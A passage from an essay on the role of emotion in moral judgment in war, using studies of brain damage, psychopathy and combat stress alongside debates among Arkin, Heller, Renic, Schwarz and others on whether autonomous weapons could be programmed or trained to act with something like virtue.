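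Immanuel Kant thought sympathy too unreliable to be the basis of morality. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he described a warm-hearted man who enjoys helping others. Kant thought the man deserved praise but denied that his acts had moral worth, because sympathy leads to the right act only by luck. The philosopher Barbara Herman gives the example of someone who kindly helps a stranger carry a heavy load out the back door of an art museum late at night, when the stranger may be stealing art. In Kant's view, the warm-hearted man's acts first have moral worth when grief extinguishes his sympathy and he continues to help others because he sees that he ought to.

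Twelve years later, however, in *The Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant told people to seek out sickrooms and debtors' prisons to strengthen their sympathy, because the feeling helps them do what the thought of duty alone might not achieve. So he and Hume could both want soldiers to be compassionate, but they would disagree about which should prevail when a soldier's feelings and principles conflict.

Machine ethicists have split along similar lines. In *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006), Colin Allen, Wendell Wallach and Iva Smit suggested that an artificial moral agent might need emotion, or something like it, as well as reason. A year later, the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson argued that emotions often carry people away and stop them from following principles they accept, so an ethical machine would do better without any. In *Responses to a Critique of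 Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), written with Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, the Andersons also said it is good that machines lack the qualities that make people morally responsible. They do not want a machine to be able to act unethically, and they want the people who designed and built it to take the blame for its behaviour.

Allen, Wallach and Smit worried about a machine that overlooks what matters in a situation, while the Andersons worried about an agent that knows the right thing to do but does something else, as people often do.

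### Brain damage and hard dilemmas

In *Damage to the Prefrontal Cortex Increases Utilitarian Moral Judgements* (2007), Michael Koenigs, Liane Young and colleagues studied six people with damage on both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low behind the forehead that helps produce social emotions. People with this damage usually have normal intelligence but show little guilt, embarrassment or compassion. The researchers compared them with 12 people who had damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 who had none. Everyone answered yes-or-no questions about 50 invented scenarios.

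The three groups gave similar answers on most of the scenarios. The patients condemned a teenage mother who kills her unwanted newborn about as readily as everyone else did. The patients' answers differed when a direct and personal harm would save more lives. In one such case, villagers are hiding from enemy soldiers who will kill them all if they hear a baby crying, and the only way to keep the baby quiet is to smother it. The patients were significantly more likely to say they would do it.

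The result counts against the idea that people need normal emotions to tell right from wrong at all, because the patients knew the ordinary rules and applied them. Emotion seems to matter in a narrower set of cases, in which a repugnant act has better consequences than the alternative. Experiments cannot settle whether emotion improves judgment in those cases, because scoring the answers requires first choosing a moral theory. A utilitarian could say that the patients gave the right answers and that everyone else was squeamish, while a believer in strict duties could say that the patients had lost something they needed.

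Later researchers questioned whether "utilitarian" was the right word. Guy Kahane and Nicholas Shackel objected in 2008 that many of the dilemmas did not set a utilitarian answer against a rule-based one. Kahane and others then found that healthy people who readily approve of such sacrifices do not tend to show more impartial concern for humanity, and some may mind harming people less. In 2010 Young and colleagues reported that patients with this kind of damage judged failed attempts at harm, including attempted murder, more permissible than other people did. This difference concerns intention and does not involve weighing some lives against others. The original finding also came from only six patients, a very small group on which to base a theory of moral judgment.

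Answers to invented dilemmas also reveal little about conduct. The neurologist Antonio Damasio, one of Koenigs's co-authors, had earlier studied a man known as EVR, who lost this part of his brain when surgeons removed a tumour. EVR did well on tests of moral reasoning and could still work out what a sensible person would do, but he no longer did it reliably. He went bankrupt, could not keep a job and divorced twice.

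### Psychopaths and caring about right and wrong

Psychopathy is marked by shallow emotion, a lack of guilt and empathy, and impulsive, antisocial behaviour. If moral judgment depends on feeling, psychopaths should judge badly. In the 2010 paper *Psychopaths Know Right from Wrong but Don't Care*, Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser gave moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders in the Netherlands, 23 offenders who were not psychopaths and 35 healthy people. The psychopaths' answers followed the same pattern as those of the other two groups. All three groups judged harm that requires physical contact less permissible than harm at a distance, even when both would save more lives than they took.

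The title gives the researchers' explanation, which challenges the first step of Hume's argument. If moral judgments by their nature motivate people, someone who sincerely judges that killing is wrong should feel at least some reluctance to kill. A sentimentalist can reply that the psychopath only reports what other people call wrong, without judging it wrong himself, as an atheist might report what counts as a sin. The experiment cannot rule this out, because a report and a judgment would produce the same answers on a questionnaire.

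The claim that psychopaths' moral judgment is normal is also doubtful. In a study from the 1990s, James Blair found that psychopaths had trouble separating moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class. They rated both as seriously wrong, perhaps because they wanted to impress the people who would decide on their release. In 2012, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues avoided this problem by telling 109 prison inmates how many of the acts were breaches of convention, so that nobody could look good by condemning everything. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well the inmates told the two kinds of act apart. But in the same year, Koenigs and others found that psychopathic prisoners with low anxiety approved of personal harms more often than other prisoners. When Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld combined the available studies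 in 2018, they found a small but real relation between psychopathy and abnormal moral judgment. With a sample of 14, Cima could easily have missed an effect of that size.

The gap between psychopaths' judgment and their behaviour is much larger. This evidence suggests that feeling matters more for refraining from wrong than for knowing what is wrong. An emotionless weapon differs from a psychopath, however, because a psychopath has desires for things like money, status or excitement that his knowledge of right and wrong fails to restrain. Arkin's governor has no such desires, and it blocks prohibited attacks whether or not the machine feels anything. People need concern for others to act on their moral knowledge, but an engineer can program a weapon to follow its rules. The harder problem for a weapon is recognizing what matters in the first place, which is the problem Allen and his colleagues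 had in mind.

### Anger and fear under fire

Some of the best evidence that emotion makes moral judgment worse comes from combat. Arkin expects robots to behave better than people partly because they would not feel anger, frustration, fear or hysteria. Stress also distorts what people perceive. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, and Arkin cites the view that "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress fit new information into the story they already believe, was partly responsible.

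Arkin's evidence on anger comes from the report of the Mental Health Advisory Team (2006) that the US Army sent to Iraq. The team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines, according to the Army's announcement of the results, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007). Ten percent reported mistreating noncombatants, which meant damaging or destroying Iraqi property, or hitting or kicking someone, when it was not necessary. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done this as soldiers with low levels. Arkin also cites the report's findings that 17% of the troops thought all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents, and that troops who had lost a team member committed more violations.

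Anger may cause some of the abuse, or heavy fighting may cause both the anger and the abuse. As with angry soldiers, the rate of abuse was almost double among soldiers who had been through heavy combat, and also among those whose screening pointed to a mental health problem. The three groups probably overlap a great deal, since soldiers who have fought hard for months have more to be angry about. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, point out that MHAT IV did not include a systematic statistical analysis of what led to misconduct. In their own study of an infantry brigade in Iraq, the frequency and intensity of combat was the strongest predictor of misconduct. Post-traumatic stress disorder, which often brings outbursts of anger, did not predict misconduct once they had taken combat into account.

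The level of misconduct is uncertain too. The Army's headline figure from the 2006 survey was 10%, but Warner and colleagues report that 13% of soldiers had damaged property unnecessarily, 6% had hit or kicked a noncombatant, and 37% had insulted or cursed one. Soldiers reported their own conduct, so the true numbers may be higher. The survey supports Arkin's view that angry soldiers treat civilians worse, but these figures don't cover killing, and a weapon that never abuses civilians could still kill them by bombing the wrong house.

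Heller's *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* brings together many laboratory and field experiments that come closer to the decision to shoot. Researchers put experienced Army Rangers and Navy SEALs through simulated combat with little sleep, extreme weather and verbal abuse, and found their thinking more impaired than that of drunk people. High anxiety reduced the shooting accuracy of experienced infantrymen by 20 to 40%. In another experiment, police officers had to decide whether to fire at suspects who either had a gun or were surrendering. Anxiety nearly doubled their mistakes, and they shot almost one in five of the surrendering suspects. Anger makes people quicker to blame and more likely to rely on stereotypes, and it carries over to people who had nothing to do with the original offence.

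That is strong evidence that fear and anger make soldiers worse at telling friend from enemy. But emotion does not account for all the errors Heller describes. In one experiment, 49 minutes of demanding mental work made soldiers 16% more likely to shoot at a target by mistake, and tiredness was enough to explain the increase. These studies also did not test compassion, so they do not rule out that a soldier who shot one surrendering man in five out of fear would have shot more if he had felt no compassion for them.

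### Soldiers who did not shoot

In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer collects cases of soldiers who had a lawful target in their sights and chose not to shoot. George Orwell, fighting the fascists in Spain, saw a man run along the top of a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell admitted that he was a poor shot, but said he held his fire partly because a man holding up his trousers was visibly a fellow creature. Emilio Lussu, an Italian officer in the First World War, had crept close to the Austrian lines when he saw a young officer light a cigarette. Lussu found that picking out one man and killing him was different from leading a hundred men against another hundred. He did not shoot, and the corporal beside him also refused when Lussu asked whether he would.

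The law did not protect the man in any of these cases, and Walzer does not say that a soldier who fired would have done wrong. He thinks the soldiers saw that the man in front of them was, for the moment, a person going about his life and no threat to anyone, which the rules of war do not take into account. Their pity came from seeing this, and it would be hard to replace with a rule, because a rule against shooting men with loose trousers would miss why that detail mattered.

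The cases also show how little pity can achieve. Robert Graves, a British officer in the First World War, was looking through his telescopic sight when he saw a German taking a bath. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he spared himself by handing the rifle to his sergeant, a better shot, who killed the German.

Heller discusses another of Walzer's examples, from Anzio in Italy during the Second World War. Some British soldiers spotted a German who was enjoying the spring day so much that he had not noticed he was exposed. They debated whether to kill him and in the end frightened him away. Their sergeant said they should have shot him, because he would now tell his friends exactly where the British trenches were. Heller sides with the sergeant and adds that the German might have gone on to execute prisoners or murder Jews. But he might also have deserted the next day. As Heller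 himself points out, the soldiers had no way of knowing, so no one can say confidently how much harm their mercy did. The sergeant's argument is better because the risk he described was immediate and fell on his own men.

### The claim that most soldiers did not fire

A few anecdotes cannot show how common such restraint is, but for a long time a statistic seemed to. S.L.A. Marshall, a US Army historian, wrote in *Men Against Fire* (1947) that no more than 15 to 25% of American infantrymen fired their weapons in a typical action. Arkin repeats the 15% figure without questioning it and adds that 80% of the men had had the opportunity to fire. The psychologist and former army officer Dave Grossman later drew on Marshall's claim to argue that people have a deep resistance to killing, and Human Rights Watch has also written of an "innate resistance to killing".

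Marshall probably made the number up. In 1988 the military historian Roger Spiller found no sign that Marshall had collected the evidence for it. John Westover, the officer who went with Marshall to many interviews in Europe, could not remember him asking soldiers whether they had fired. Marshall's surviving notebooks contained no calculations of the number. Robert Engen later read questionnaires that Canadian infantry officers had filled in during the same war and found little sign of men refusing to fire. Some officers complained that their men fired too much.

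Even if the 15% figure were accurate, it would be weak evidence of compassion. A rifleman may hold his fire because he is terrified, cannot see anyone, or does not want to give away his position. Arkin also reports that half of the F-86 fighter pilots in one study of the Korean War never fired their guns, but in a dogfight that could easily be due to skill and luck. He cites these numbers to show how hard it is to turn people into fighters, which makes reluctance to shoot sound like a defect, while campaigners against autonomous weapons treat the same reluctance as morally valuable.

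On the other side, Heller writes that nearly 90% of soldiers will kill when the law entitles them to. He bases this on a figure from Vietnam that he found in a chapter on responsibility for military robots, but that figure is the share of soldiers who shot at the enemy during combat. Most of them would have been shooting at men who were shooting back, or into a line of trees, so the figure is very weak evidence of what they would have done if they had come upon an enemy in the bath. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how often soldiers spare people they could lawfully kill.

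### Compassion as a safeguard

Human Rights Watch accepts that autonomous weapons would not act out of fear or anger, but objects that they would also lack compassion, which it calls "a key safeguard against the killing of civilians". In *Losing Humanity* (2012), it applied this objection to repression as well, arguing that troops ordered to fire on their own people may refuse and turn on their ruler, whereas machines would not.

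Heller replies that much modern killing happens at a distance, and compassion has little chance to work on someone who drops bombs from 25,000 feet. Compassion also cannot prevent mistakes. He cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that it caused 50% in Afghanistan alone. When soldiers kill civilians deliberately, compassion has already failed, and he argues that this is common. He cites a list of 20 places where armed groups or governments were each intentionally killing more than 1,000 civilians a year. He concludes that compassion saves far fewer lives than are lost because of stress and anger.

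The estimates do limit how many deaths compassion could prevent. But even if misidentification caused half or even 70% of the civilian deaths, the rest include people whose deaths an attacker foresaw and accepted. A commander who cares about the family next door might prevent some of those deaths by waiting an hour or choosing a smaller bomb. The massacres Heller cites are also a strange argument for autonomous weapons, since an army that intends to massacre civilians will not buy weapons designed to prevent it.

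Heller replies to the argument about illegal orders by pointing to several roboticists who think engineers could build the basic rules of the laws of war into a weapon so that no operator could override them. Such a weapon could not attack anyone it had identified as a civilian, even if ordered to, while human soldiers usually obey. This would protect civilians against a rogue lieutenant, but much less against a government that controls the software and can decide who counts as a civilian. The government could update the software to classify a crowd in a square as "armed rioters", while a conscript given the same description might see his aunt in the crowd and refuse to fire. Heller's reply does least to answer this version of the Human Rights Watch argument, although the argument depends on soldiers refusing more often than they have in most massacres.

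### Killing without anger

Arkin and Heller both treat atrocity mainly as a failure of self-control. Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, argue that this leaves out much of the history, because many of the worst crimes in war were calm and well organized. During the Second Boer War, the British commander Herbert Kitchener cleared the countryside of guerrillas in systematic drives organized like a sporting shoot. His army measured success by a weekly "bag" and swept up women and children as well. In Nazi concentration camps, prisoners wore coloured triangles showing the category the guards had assigned them to. Renic and Schwarz use these extreme cases to show a process that also occurs in milder forms, and they do not equate autonomous weapons with genocide.

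The Vietnam War is a more relevant case. Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense and a former head of the Ford Motor Company, tried to manage the war with statistics. The main measure of progress was the number of enemy dead, which gave units a reason to kill as many suspected enemies as they could and to define the enemy loosely. Anyone in a conical hat or black pajamas might count. One US medic said that the body count created "a real incentivizing of death". Renic and Schwarz see a similar drift in the American drone programme. It first targeted confirmed senior terrorists, but its standards fell as the killing became routine. President Obama later said that the machinery of the programme had started to become too easy to use and that he had to remind people that the strikes were not target practice.

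To explain how ordinary people take part, they use the work of the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who described three processes that weaken moral restraint:

- *Authorization*: someone with legitimate authority orders or tolerates the violence, and those who carry it out hand their own judgment over to him.
- *Routinization*: the work is broken into small procedures, so that people attend to the details and meet few occasions to ask what it is for.
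- *Dehumanization*: the victims lose their standing as people to whom moral rules apply.

Renic and Schwarz think that autonomous weapons strengthen all three. The computer takes the place of the superior officer, and operators tend to defer to it even though they only half understand it. Each person handles one part of the process, such as labelling images or setting thresholds. The software represents a man as a pattern of data that scores above a set threshold.

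Arkin's own article contains support for this view. He reprints a list of twelve reasons why people kill civilians in war, and only revenge and the lust for power are plainly passions. Others are unemotional, such as killing civilians because it helps the war effort or because they might become fighters later. An owner who thinks this way can put civilians on a weapon's target list even if, as Arkin says, such thinking is alien to AI and will probably remain so. He also acknowledges that distance allows a "numbed killing" in which people hardly register that they have killed anyone.

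The history shows that taking the anger out of killing is not enough to make it humane, but it does not show that a calm system is generally worse than an angry soldier. Renic and Schwarz chose their cases because atrocities happened in them, and they grant that the laws of war are themselves a kind of system that restrains violence. Hatred was usually present too. Kelman himself counted long-standing hostility, often racial, as a substantial part of mass killing, though not its main cause. In Vietnam, headquarters pressed troops for high body counts, frightened and vengeful men on patrol committed much of the brutality, and the pressure and the emotions made each other worse.

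### Real soldiers and imagined machines

Heller's central complaint is that critics compare autonomous weapons with an idealized soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and keeps his bad feelings out of his decisions. In their reply, *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic (2025) deny that any serious objection depends on this comparison. They say that critics know soldiers are flawed, and that the laws of war were written for flawed people. Their own objection is that machines cannot understand what killing someone means.

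This is true of only some critics. Human Rights Watch calls compassion a key safeguard, which is a claim about how real soldiers behave, so Heller is entitled to ask for evidence.

Schwarz and Renic are more convincing when they turn the complaint around and argue that Heller compares real soldiers with an imagined machine. He supports his claims about the machine's powers of recognition with a company's claim of 94.78% accuracy and a promotional video for a scanner that finds concealed weapons in shopping malls and hotels. Computer vision has improved a great deal since, but a doorway scanner doesn't show that a machine could recognize a man with his hands up in smoke. Real systems also have human operators, who may work under pressure too. Schwarz and Renic describe operators of Project Maven, a Pentagon targeting system, who could sign off as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every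 45 seconds. An operator working at that speed may be neither angry nor afraid, but he has hardly any time to feel compassion or to think.

Heller's argument that fear and anger harm judgment still holds after this exchange. He also concludes that war fought by machines will therefore cause less needless death, but this needs evidence about how often machines make mistakes that don't come from emotion, such as shooting a surrendering man after misidentifying his white shirt as part of a uniform.

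### Emotion in legal judgment

Heller also argues that compassion has no place in applying the law, because the laws of war don't require anyone to spare a lawful target. A soldier who spares one is making an ethical choice.

Greipl, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rupture of the Rationalist Assumption of IHL Decisions*, objects that lawyers tend to imagine the ideal decision-maker as a person without emotions, which makes a machine look like the better candidate. She cites Damasio's finding that brain damage which dulls emotion also damages the ability to decide. She argues that people need emotion to choose between competing values, and that proportionality under international humanitarian law (IHL) requires such a choice because nobody can put military advantage and civilian lives on a single scale. If she is right, critics of autonomous weapons could base their case on the law itself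 instead of on ethics outside it.

Heller may be right about mercy and Greipl about proportionality. The law does not require pity for a lawful target, but it does require someone to judge whether civilian harm is excessive. When Wright asked about proportionality, one answer he heard was damage that would "shock the conscience", a standard that relies on feeling. Koenigs's patients suggest that the judgment might depend on who makes it. A commander with social emotions as weak as theirs might accept more civilian deaths for a larger gain, and could defend each decision with arithmetic.

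But Greipl goes too far when she concludes that no rational decision is possible without emotion. Koenigs's patients answered most of the questions as other people did. Damasio's work is about how *human* brains reach decisions, and it leaves open whether something built differently could reach them another way. A machine could also apply a limit that people with normal emotions had set in advance, although such a limit can go out of date, like Zając's price tags.

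On the ICRC's blog, the law lecturer Joanna Wilson argues that emotion is a source of strength in war because it prompts empathy and caution when a situation is unclear, and so restrains violence. She concedes that it also leads to revenge killings and does not prevent calculated cruelty. But she denies that machines solve the problem, because nobody can fully explain how learned systems reach their results, which makes them arguably no more predictable than people. However, a system that is hard to explain is not necessarily hard to predict. Engineers can put an opaque system through the same test ten thousand times and count its errors, which they cannot do with a frightened nineteen-year-old soldier, though the error rate may not hold in a new place.

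Wilson also holds that decisions in war *ought* to be difficult. This is plausible for a commander deciding whether to bomb a village, since someone who finds the decision easy may not look for an alternative. It is less plausible for a soldier who has half a second to tell whether a boy is holding a phone or a grenade. Distress will not help the soldier see what is in the boy's hand, and the evidence from the anxious police officers suggests it will probably make that harder.

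### Compassion without rage

Compassion and rage can be separated in people, but sometimes the compassion is lost and the rage remains, the reverse of what a designer would want. A 1996 study by Jordan Grafman and colleagues compared 279 American veterans who had suffered penetrating head wounds in Vietnam with 57 who had not. According to people who knew them, veterans with damage to the ventromedial part of the frontal lobe, the area that Koenigs later studied, were more aggressive than either the uninjured men or those with wounds elsewhere. Most of the aggression was verbal. Damage to this area typically blunts guilt and compassion, but in these men it left anger in place and perhaps removed a restraint on it.

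Compassion and the desire for revenge may also have a common root. In the Iraq survey, troops who had lost a member of their team committed more violations, and Arkin lists heavy losses among a unit's own troops as a cause of revenge. A soldier who did not care about his friends would not want to avenge them. In Haidt's account of anger, people also become angry on behalf of victims they feel sorry for. The more vividly someone feels one side's suffering, the more he may want to punish the other side.

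Compassion does not have to lead to rage. Orwell and Lussu pitied an enemy, and their pity did not make them hate anyone. Compassion seems to be dangerous when it extends only to one's own group. Armies have some influence over how far soldiers' compassion extends and what they do with their anger. In the brigade that Warner and colleagues studied, officers led 60- to 90-minute discussions built around clips from war films, including a scene in *Platoon* in which enraged soldiers attack villagers. The discussions covered how to cope with stress and which signs should worry a leader, such as cursing at civilians or killing animals.

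| Soldiers' answers | Before training (397 soldiers) | After training (421 soldiers) |
|---|---|---|
| Had damaged or destroyed private property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Would report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant | 36.0% | 58.9% |

The comparison has weaknesses. The researchers surveyed the same brigade twice, with no untrained brigade for comparison, while violence in Iraq was falling. Soldiers who had just been trained also knew what the right answers were. Still, the results are some evidence that training can improve soldiers' judgment without removing their emotions, contrary to Heller's claim that one can hardly improve it. Heller is more persuasive about the heat of combat, where telling people to suppress a feeling does not work and can make it stronger. Greipl mentions research on AI systems that would help people notice and regulate their emotions, which would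 support soldiers instead of replacing them.

An engineer can easily write software with a variable for civilian suffering and none for revenge. A robot built that way could not hate anyone, but it could still favor its own side. Arkin's simulated guilt gave infinite weight to friendly casualties, the same partiality that leads a grieving soldier to take revenge.

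## Virtue: character and practical wisdom instead of a code

Virtue ethics gives emotion a role that the other theories do not. Aristotle thought that having the right feelings was part of being good, and that someone who did the right thing with the wrong feelings still fell short. On a rule-based view, emotion can help people keep a rule or tempt them to break it, but the rule would be the same if nobody felt anything. Consequentialists count feelings such as grief among an act's results, and they care how anger or pity changes what people do.

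### Aristotle on getting feelings right

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle argued that people can feel fear, anger or pity too much or too little. A good person feels them at the right time, about the right things, towards the right people and to the right degree. The right degree depends on the situation, so a good person would feel almost no anger over a spilled drink but a great deal over a massacre. Aristotle ranked the self-controlled person, who wants to do wrong but stops himself, below the virtuous person, who doesn't want to. A soldier who longs to beat a prisoner but obeys the regulations is only self-controlled.

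Well-trained feelings also help people notice what matters. In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle defined pity as pain at a serious harm that befalls someone who does not deserve it, so anyone who feels pity has already noticed the harm and judged it undeserved. Before thinking of any rule, a soldier with well-trained pity may see that a man is limping and has dropped his weapon. Badly trained feelings distort what people see, as they did for the anxious police officers who shot surrendering suspects. Aristotle could therefore accept both the evidence that fear and anger make soldiers worse and the stories of soldiers whose pity made them better. He would have trained soldiers' emotions, whereas Arkin wants to keep fear and anger out of the decision.

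People acquire virtues by practice. Vallor (2013) uses honesty as an example in *The Future of Military Virtue*. A learner begins by copying an honest person, comes to see why honesty is good, and eventually knows whom to tell the truth, when, and how much. Aristotle also required a virtuous person to know what he is doing, to choose the act for its own sake, and to act from a firm character. Weapons software could easily be consistent, but it is hard to see how it would choose mercy for its own sake. Engineers who want a virtuous weapon are mostly aiming for one that *behaves* as a virtuous soldier would.

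### A character for a military role

Lin, Abney and Bekey (2008) made an early proposal of this kind in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, which the US Navy's research office paid for. They argued that a robot with only fixed rules could do horrible things in situations its programmers had not foreseen, and that a robot that learned only from experience would have nothing to fall back on in a new situation. They therefore preferred a hybrid of fixed rules and learned dispositions. They considered training the robot to be altruistic, but a military robot has to kill some people, so they wanted it to be fierce towards enemies, helpful to allies, and reliable in telling them apart.

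Virtue ethics suited them because many virtues depend on a person's role. Good eyesight, for example, is a virtue in a rifleman. But a lack of conscience might help a hitman do his job, so they added that a true virtue must also contribute to human flourishing overall. A military therefore cannot work out its robots' virtues just by asking what makes them effective.

For the learned part, Lin and colleagues suggested neural networks, which adjust to many examples until they respond well to new ones. Some philosophers had compared this to the way Aristotle thought people form good habits. Engineers would directly program a separate description of the virtues, to be used to evaluate the robot's actions and help explain them. The team left open whether the robot would also need emotions or something that worked like them.

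For the near future, they wanted something much more modest, a robot that has a "virtuous partial character" and enters only situations it can handle. In practice this would mostly mean obeying the laws of war and the rules of engagement as a substitute for a complete morality, so the first such robot would have been hard to tell apart from one with Arkin's governor.

The philosopher Don Howard's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, adapted from a November 2022 journal article, is more ambitious. Howard would keep Arkin's rules, and perhaps a calculation of consequences, but would also have the machine learn habits of moral response much as children do. His main reason is that nobody can write a rule for every situation, the same objection that Purves and his colleagues raised against coded ethics.

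In *Artificial virtuous agents*, Stenseke (2021) observed that virtue ethics was a popular suggestion for moral machines but that hardly anyone had tried to implement its core ideas. In *Just War Tradition and Ethical Frameworks*, Bain (2026) told a US Army ethics symposium that no weapon could yet create its own ethical framework and operate independently of people.

### What the machine would learn from

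*The Virtuous Machine* (Berberich and Diepold, 2018) explores one answer, which is to have a machine imitate moral exemplars, people of outstanding character. For a weapon, each training example could pair what an exemplary soldier saw and heard with what he did next, such as firing, waiting, shouting a warning or moving closer. Engineers would adjust the network until its choices matched those of the exemplars, then test it on new scenes.

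Good examples would be hard to find, because armies keep better records of the shots soldiers take than of the shots they decide against. A recording also shows what a soldier did but not what he noticed. A film of Robert Graves in his trench would show an officer lowering a rifle and handing it to his sergeant, who fires. A network trained on the film could not distinguish reluctance to kill a naked man from trouble seeing the target. If the exemplars happened to hold their fire mostly at dusk, the network might learn to hold fire in poor light.

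Asking the exemplars to explain their choices would help, because modern language models can learn from written explanations, which the networks of 2008 could not usefully do. But people are often wrong about why they acted, and a soldier describing his best moment has reasons to embellish it.

### A child picks up a rifle

Suppose a fighter lies dead in a street after a gun battle, with his rifle beside him. A boy of about ten comes out of a doorway, picks up the rifle and turns towards a patrol 80 metres away. An autonomous weapon is guarding the patrol.

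With a **coded rule**, the outcome depends on the wording. If the rule treats anyone carrying a rifle as hostile, the weapon fires as soon as the boy lifts the rifle. If it requires a hostile act or clear hostile intent, the weapon waits, but it has to determine whether a heavy rifle swinging round in a child's arms counts as aiming. A rule against ever shooting children would protect him, but it would also stop the weapon from firing if he began to shoot at the patrol, and fighters who learned of the rule might start sending children.

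A **damage calculation** needs probabilities. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the boy will shoot at the patrol and a 10% chance that he will kill a soldier if he does. Holding fire then leads to 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 expected deaths, while firing leads to about one, the boy's. The program holds fire unless it is set to weight a soldier's life at more than 200 times the boy's. But if the software has already classified him as a combatant, his death doesn't count in the legal test of proportionality, and even a tiny risk to the patrol favours firing. The moral question is therefore mostly settled by the classification, before any expected deaths are calculated.

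A **trained disposition** responds to the whole scene. It might detect that the boy is dragging the rifle by its barrel, that he keeps looking back at the doorway, or that a woman there is screaming at him. A good soldier would notice these things and might shout at the boy to drop the rifle. The machine could do the same through a loudspeaker, or move between him and the patrol, since nobody dies if a bullet hits the machine. This is probably the best response available, but the machine will choose it only if it has learned from the right examples. If most of the armed children in its training data were child soldiers firing at troops, it may have learned to shoot sooner.

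| Approach | What it needs | How it could wrongly kill the boy |
|---|---|---|
| Coded rule | A definition of "hostile", and sensors that can detect what the definition mentions | The definition covers anyone who holds a rifle |
| Damage calculation | Probabilities, a value for each life, and a prior decision on whether he is a target | The software has classified him as a combatant |
| Trained disposition | Many similar scenes in which people of good judgment chose well | The examples taught it that armed children attack |

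Human Rights Watch has used a similar case, in which a frightened mother runs after two children with toy guns near a soldier. It argued that a soldier could identify with her fear and see that the children were playing. This argument is Aristotelian, because the soldier's own feelings help him read the scene. But a machine might learn to recognize a frightened mother from thousands of recordings without having been frightened itself. Tests would be needed to establish whether it had learned this well enough.

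### Testing for good character

Howard would test whether a weapon can comply with detailed guidelines in realistic scenarios. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires states to determine whether a new weapon would break international law, and these tests would let them check a weapon's behaviour without its maker revealing how it works. The test would depend on what the weapon is used for. Britain's Brimstone missile, which can find its own targets inside a set area, only needs to tell apart kinds of vehicle, such as battle tanks and passenger cars, whereas a robot sentry at a checkpoint would have to make much finer distinctions.

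The tests are therefore easiest for the weapons that least need good character. To be 95% confident that a sentry chooses wrongly less than once in 1,000 scenes, testers would have to run about 3,000 scenes without a mistake, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Those scenes would also have to resemble the ones the sentry will meet in war. If the testers never thought of a boy dragging a rifle by the barrel, they would learn little from 3,000 successes at a checkpoint about what the machine would do to him.

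Another proposal is a *moral military Turing test*, which the Danish researcher Anne Gerdes used as a starting point for discussing how to program military robots. In Alan Turing's original test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. In the moral version, the conversation is about right and wrong, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably pick it out. In a military version, the judge could ask both what to do about the boy with the rifle, and why. Gerdes found a hybrid of programmed theory and learning promising, but she doubted that a computer could have practical wisdom.

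Such a test would reward talking well about morality, which is different from acting well, as Damasio's patient EVR showed. Even if judges could not tell the machine from an ordinary soldier, it might not be good enough, given what soldiers admitted in the Iraq survey. A judge might also identify the machine because it gave better answers. It would make more sense to put the machine and some soldiers through the same simulated scenes, hide which was which, and ask judges whose conduct was worse.

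### Whose character?

Lin and colleagues did not think they needed to decide whether ethics is objective, because an American military robot would follow the US military's code. Howard welcomes moral diversity among robots in general. Saudi and European care robots, for example, might differ over touching or looking at unveiled bodies. In war, however, he says international law and just war theory already supply a consensus.

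This answer weakens his argument. If the law settled a case, a programmer could write the rule, and the weapon would not need a trained character. A trained character is most useful where the law gives no answer, but the consensus doesn't extend to those cases. British soldiers at Anzio spared a German whom their sergeant would have shot, and the law allowed either choice. An army that wanted its weapons to win battles would probably train them to act like the sergeant, while Walzer's readers might prefer the soldiers. Asking for a "virtuous" weapon doesn't settle the disagreement, because each side could say that a good soldier would act as it prefers.

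### Courage without danger

For Aristotle, courage concerned fear, above all the fear of death in battle. He said that someone who feared nothing would be a kind of madman, or insensible to pain. By this standard a weapon can't be courageous, because it has nothing to lose and no fear to master. Tonkens (2012), in *Out of character*, adds that sending robots to war would give human soldiers fewer chances to be brave, and he suspects that Aristotle would have been appalled.

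Whether a weapon can be brave matters less to the people it might kill than how it acts. They benefit from what courage makes a soldier do, such as waiting another second to see whether a boy is really aiming. Soldiers need courage to wait because they are afraid. A machine can wait without it, which is why Howard and Arkin both count its lack of fear as an advantage.

Mercy is harder to do without. Sparing someone doesn't require being in danger, but it does require a reason to hold back from an attack that the law and the orders permit, and a weapon would need permission to act on that reason. Lin and colleagues assumed that military robots would always have obedience to their commanders as a goal, and used this to argue against giving the robots a Kantian ethics, since Kant thought moral agents must be able to set their own goals. The same assumption is a problem for their own proposal,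 because a robot that must carry out every lawful order can choose a careful way of attacking but can't let a lawful target go.

### Would a virtuous engineer build one?

Tonkens argues that anyone who builds virtue ethics into a machine should first ask whether virtue ethics permits building it. He calls this a demand for consistency, and he thinks virtuous machines fail it. Part of his worry is that a machine autonomous enough to have a character might also have interests and rights, and its makers would be assigning it duties without its consent. He compares this with designing an autonomous sex robot that cannot refuse. Engineers could avoid the problem by making the machine less autonomous, but then it would not be the moral agent they set out to create.

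Zárdai (2023) presents a similar dilemma in *Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War*: machines either cannot make moral judgments or have capacities much like ours. This is a serious problem for someone who wants a machine with real virtues, but much less of a problem for someone proposing a weapon with functional dispositions, which feels nothing and has no welfare to harm. Lin and Howard could accept that their machines would be virtuous only in behaviour and still claim that the behaviour saves lives.

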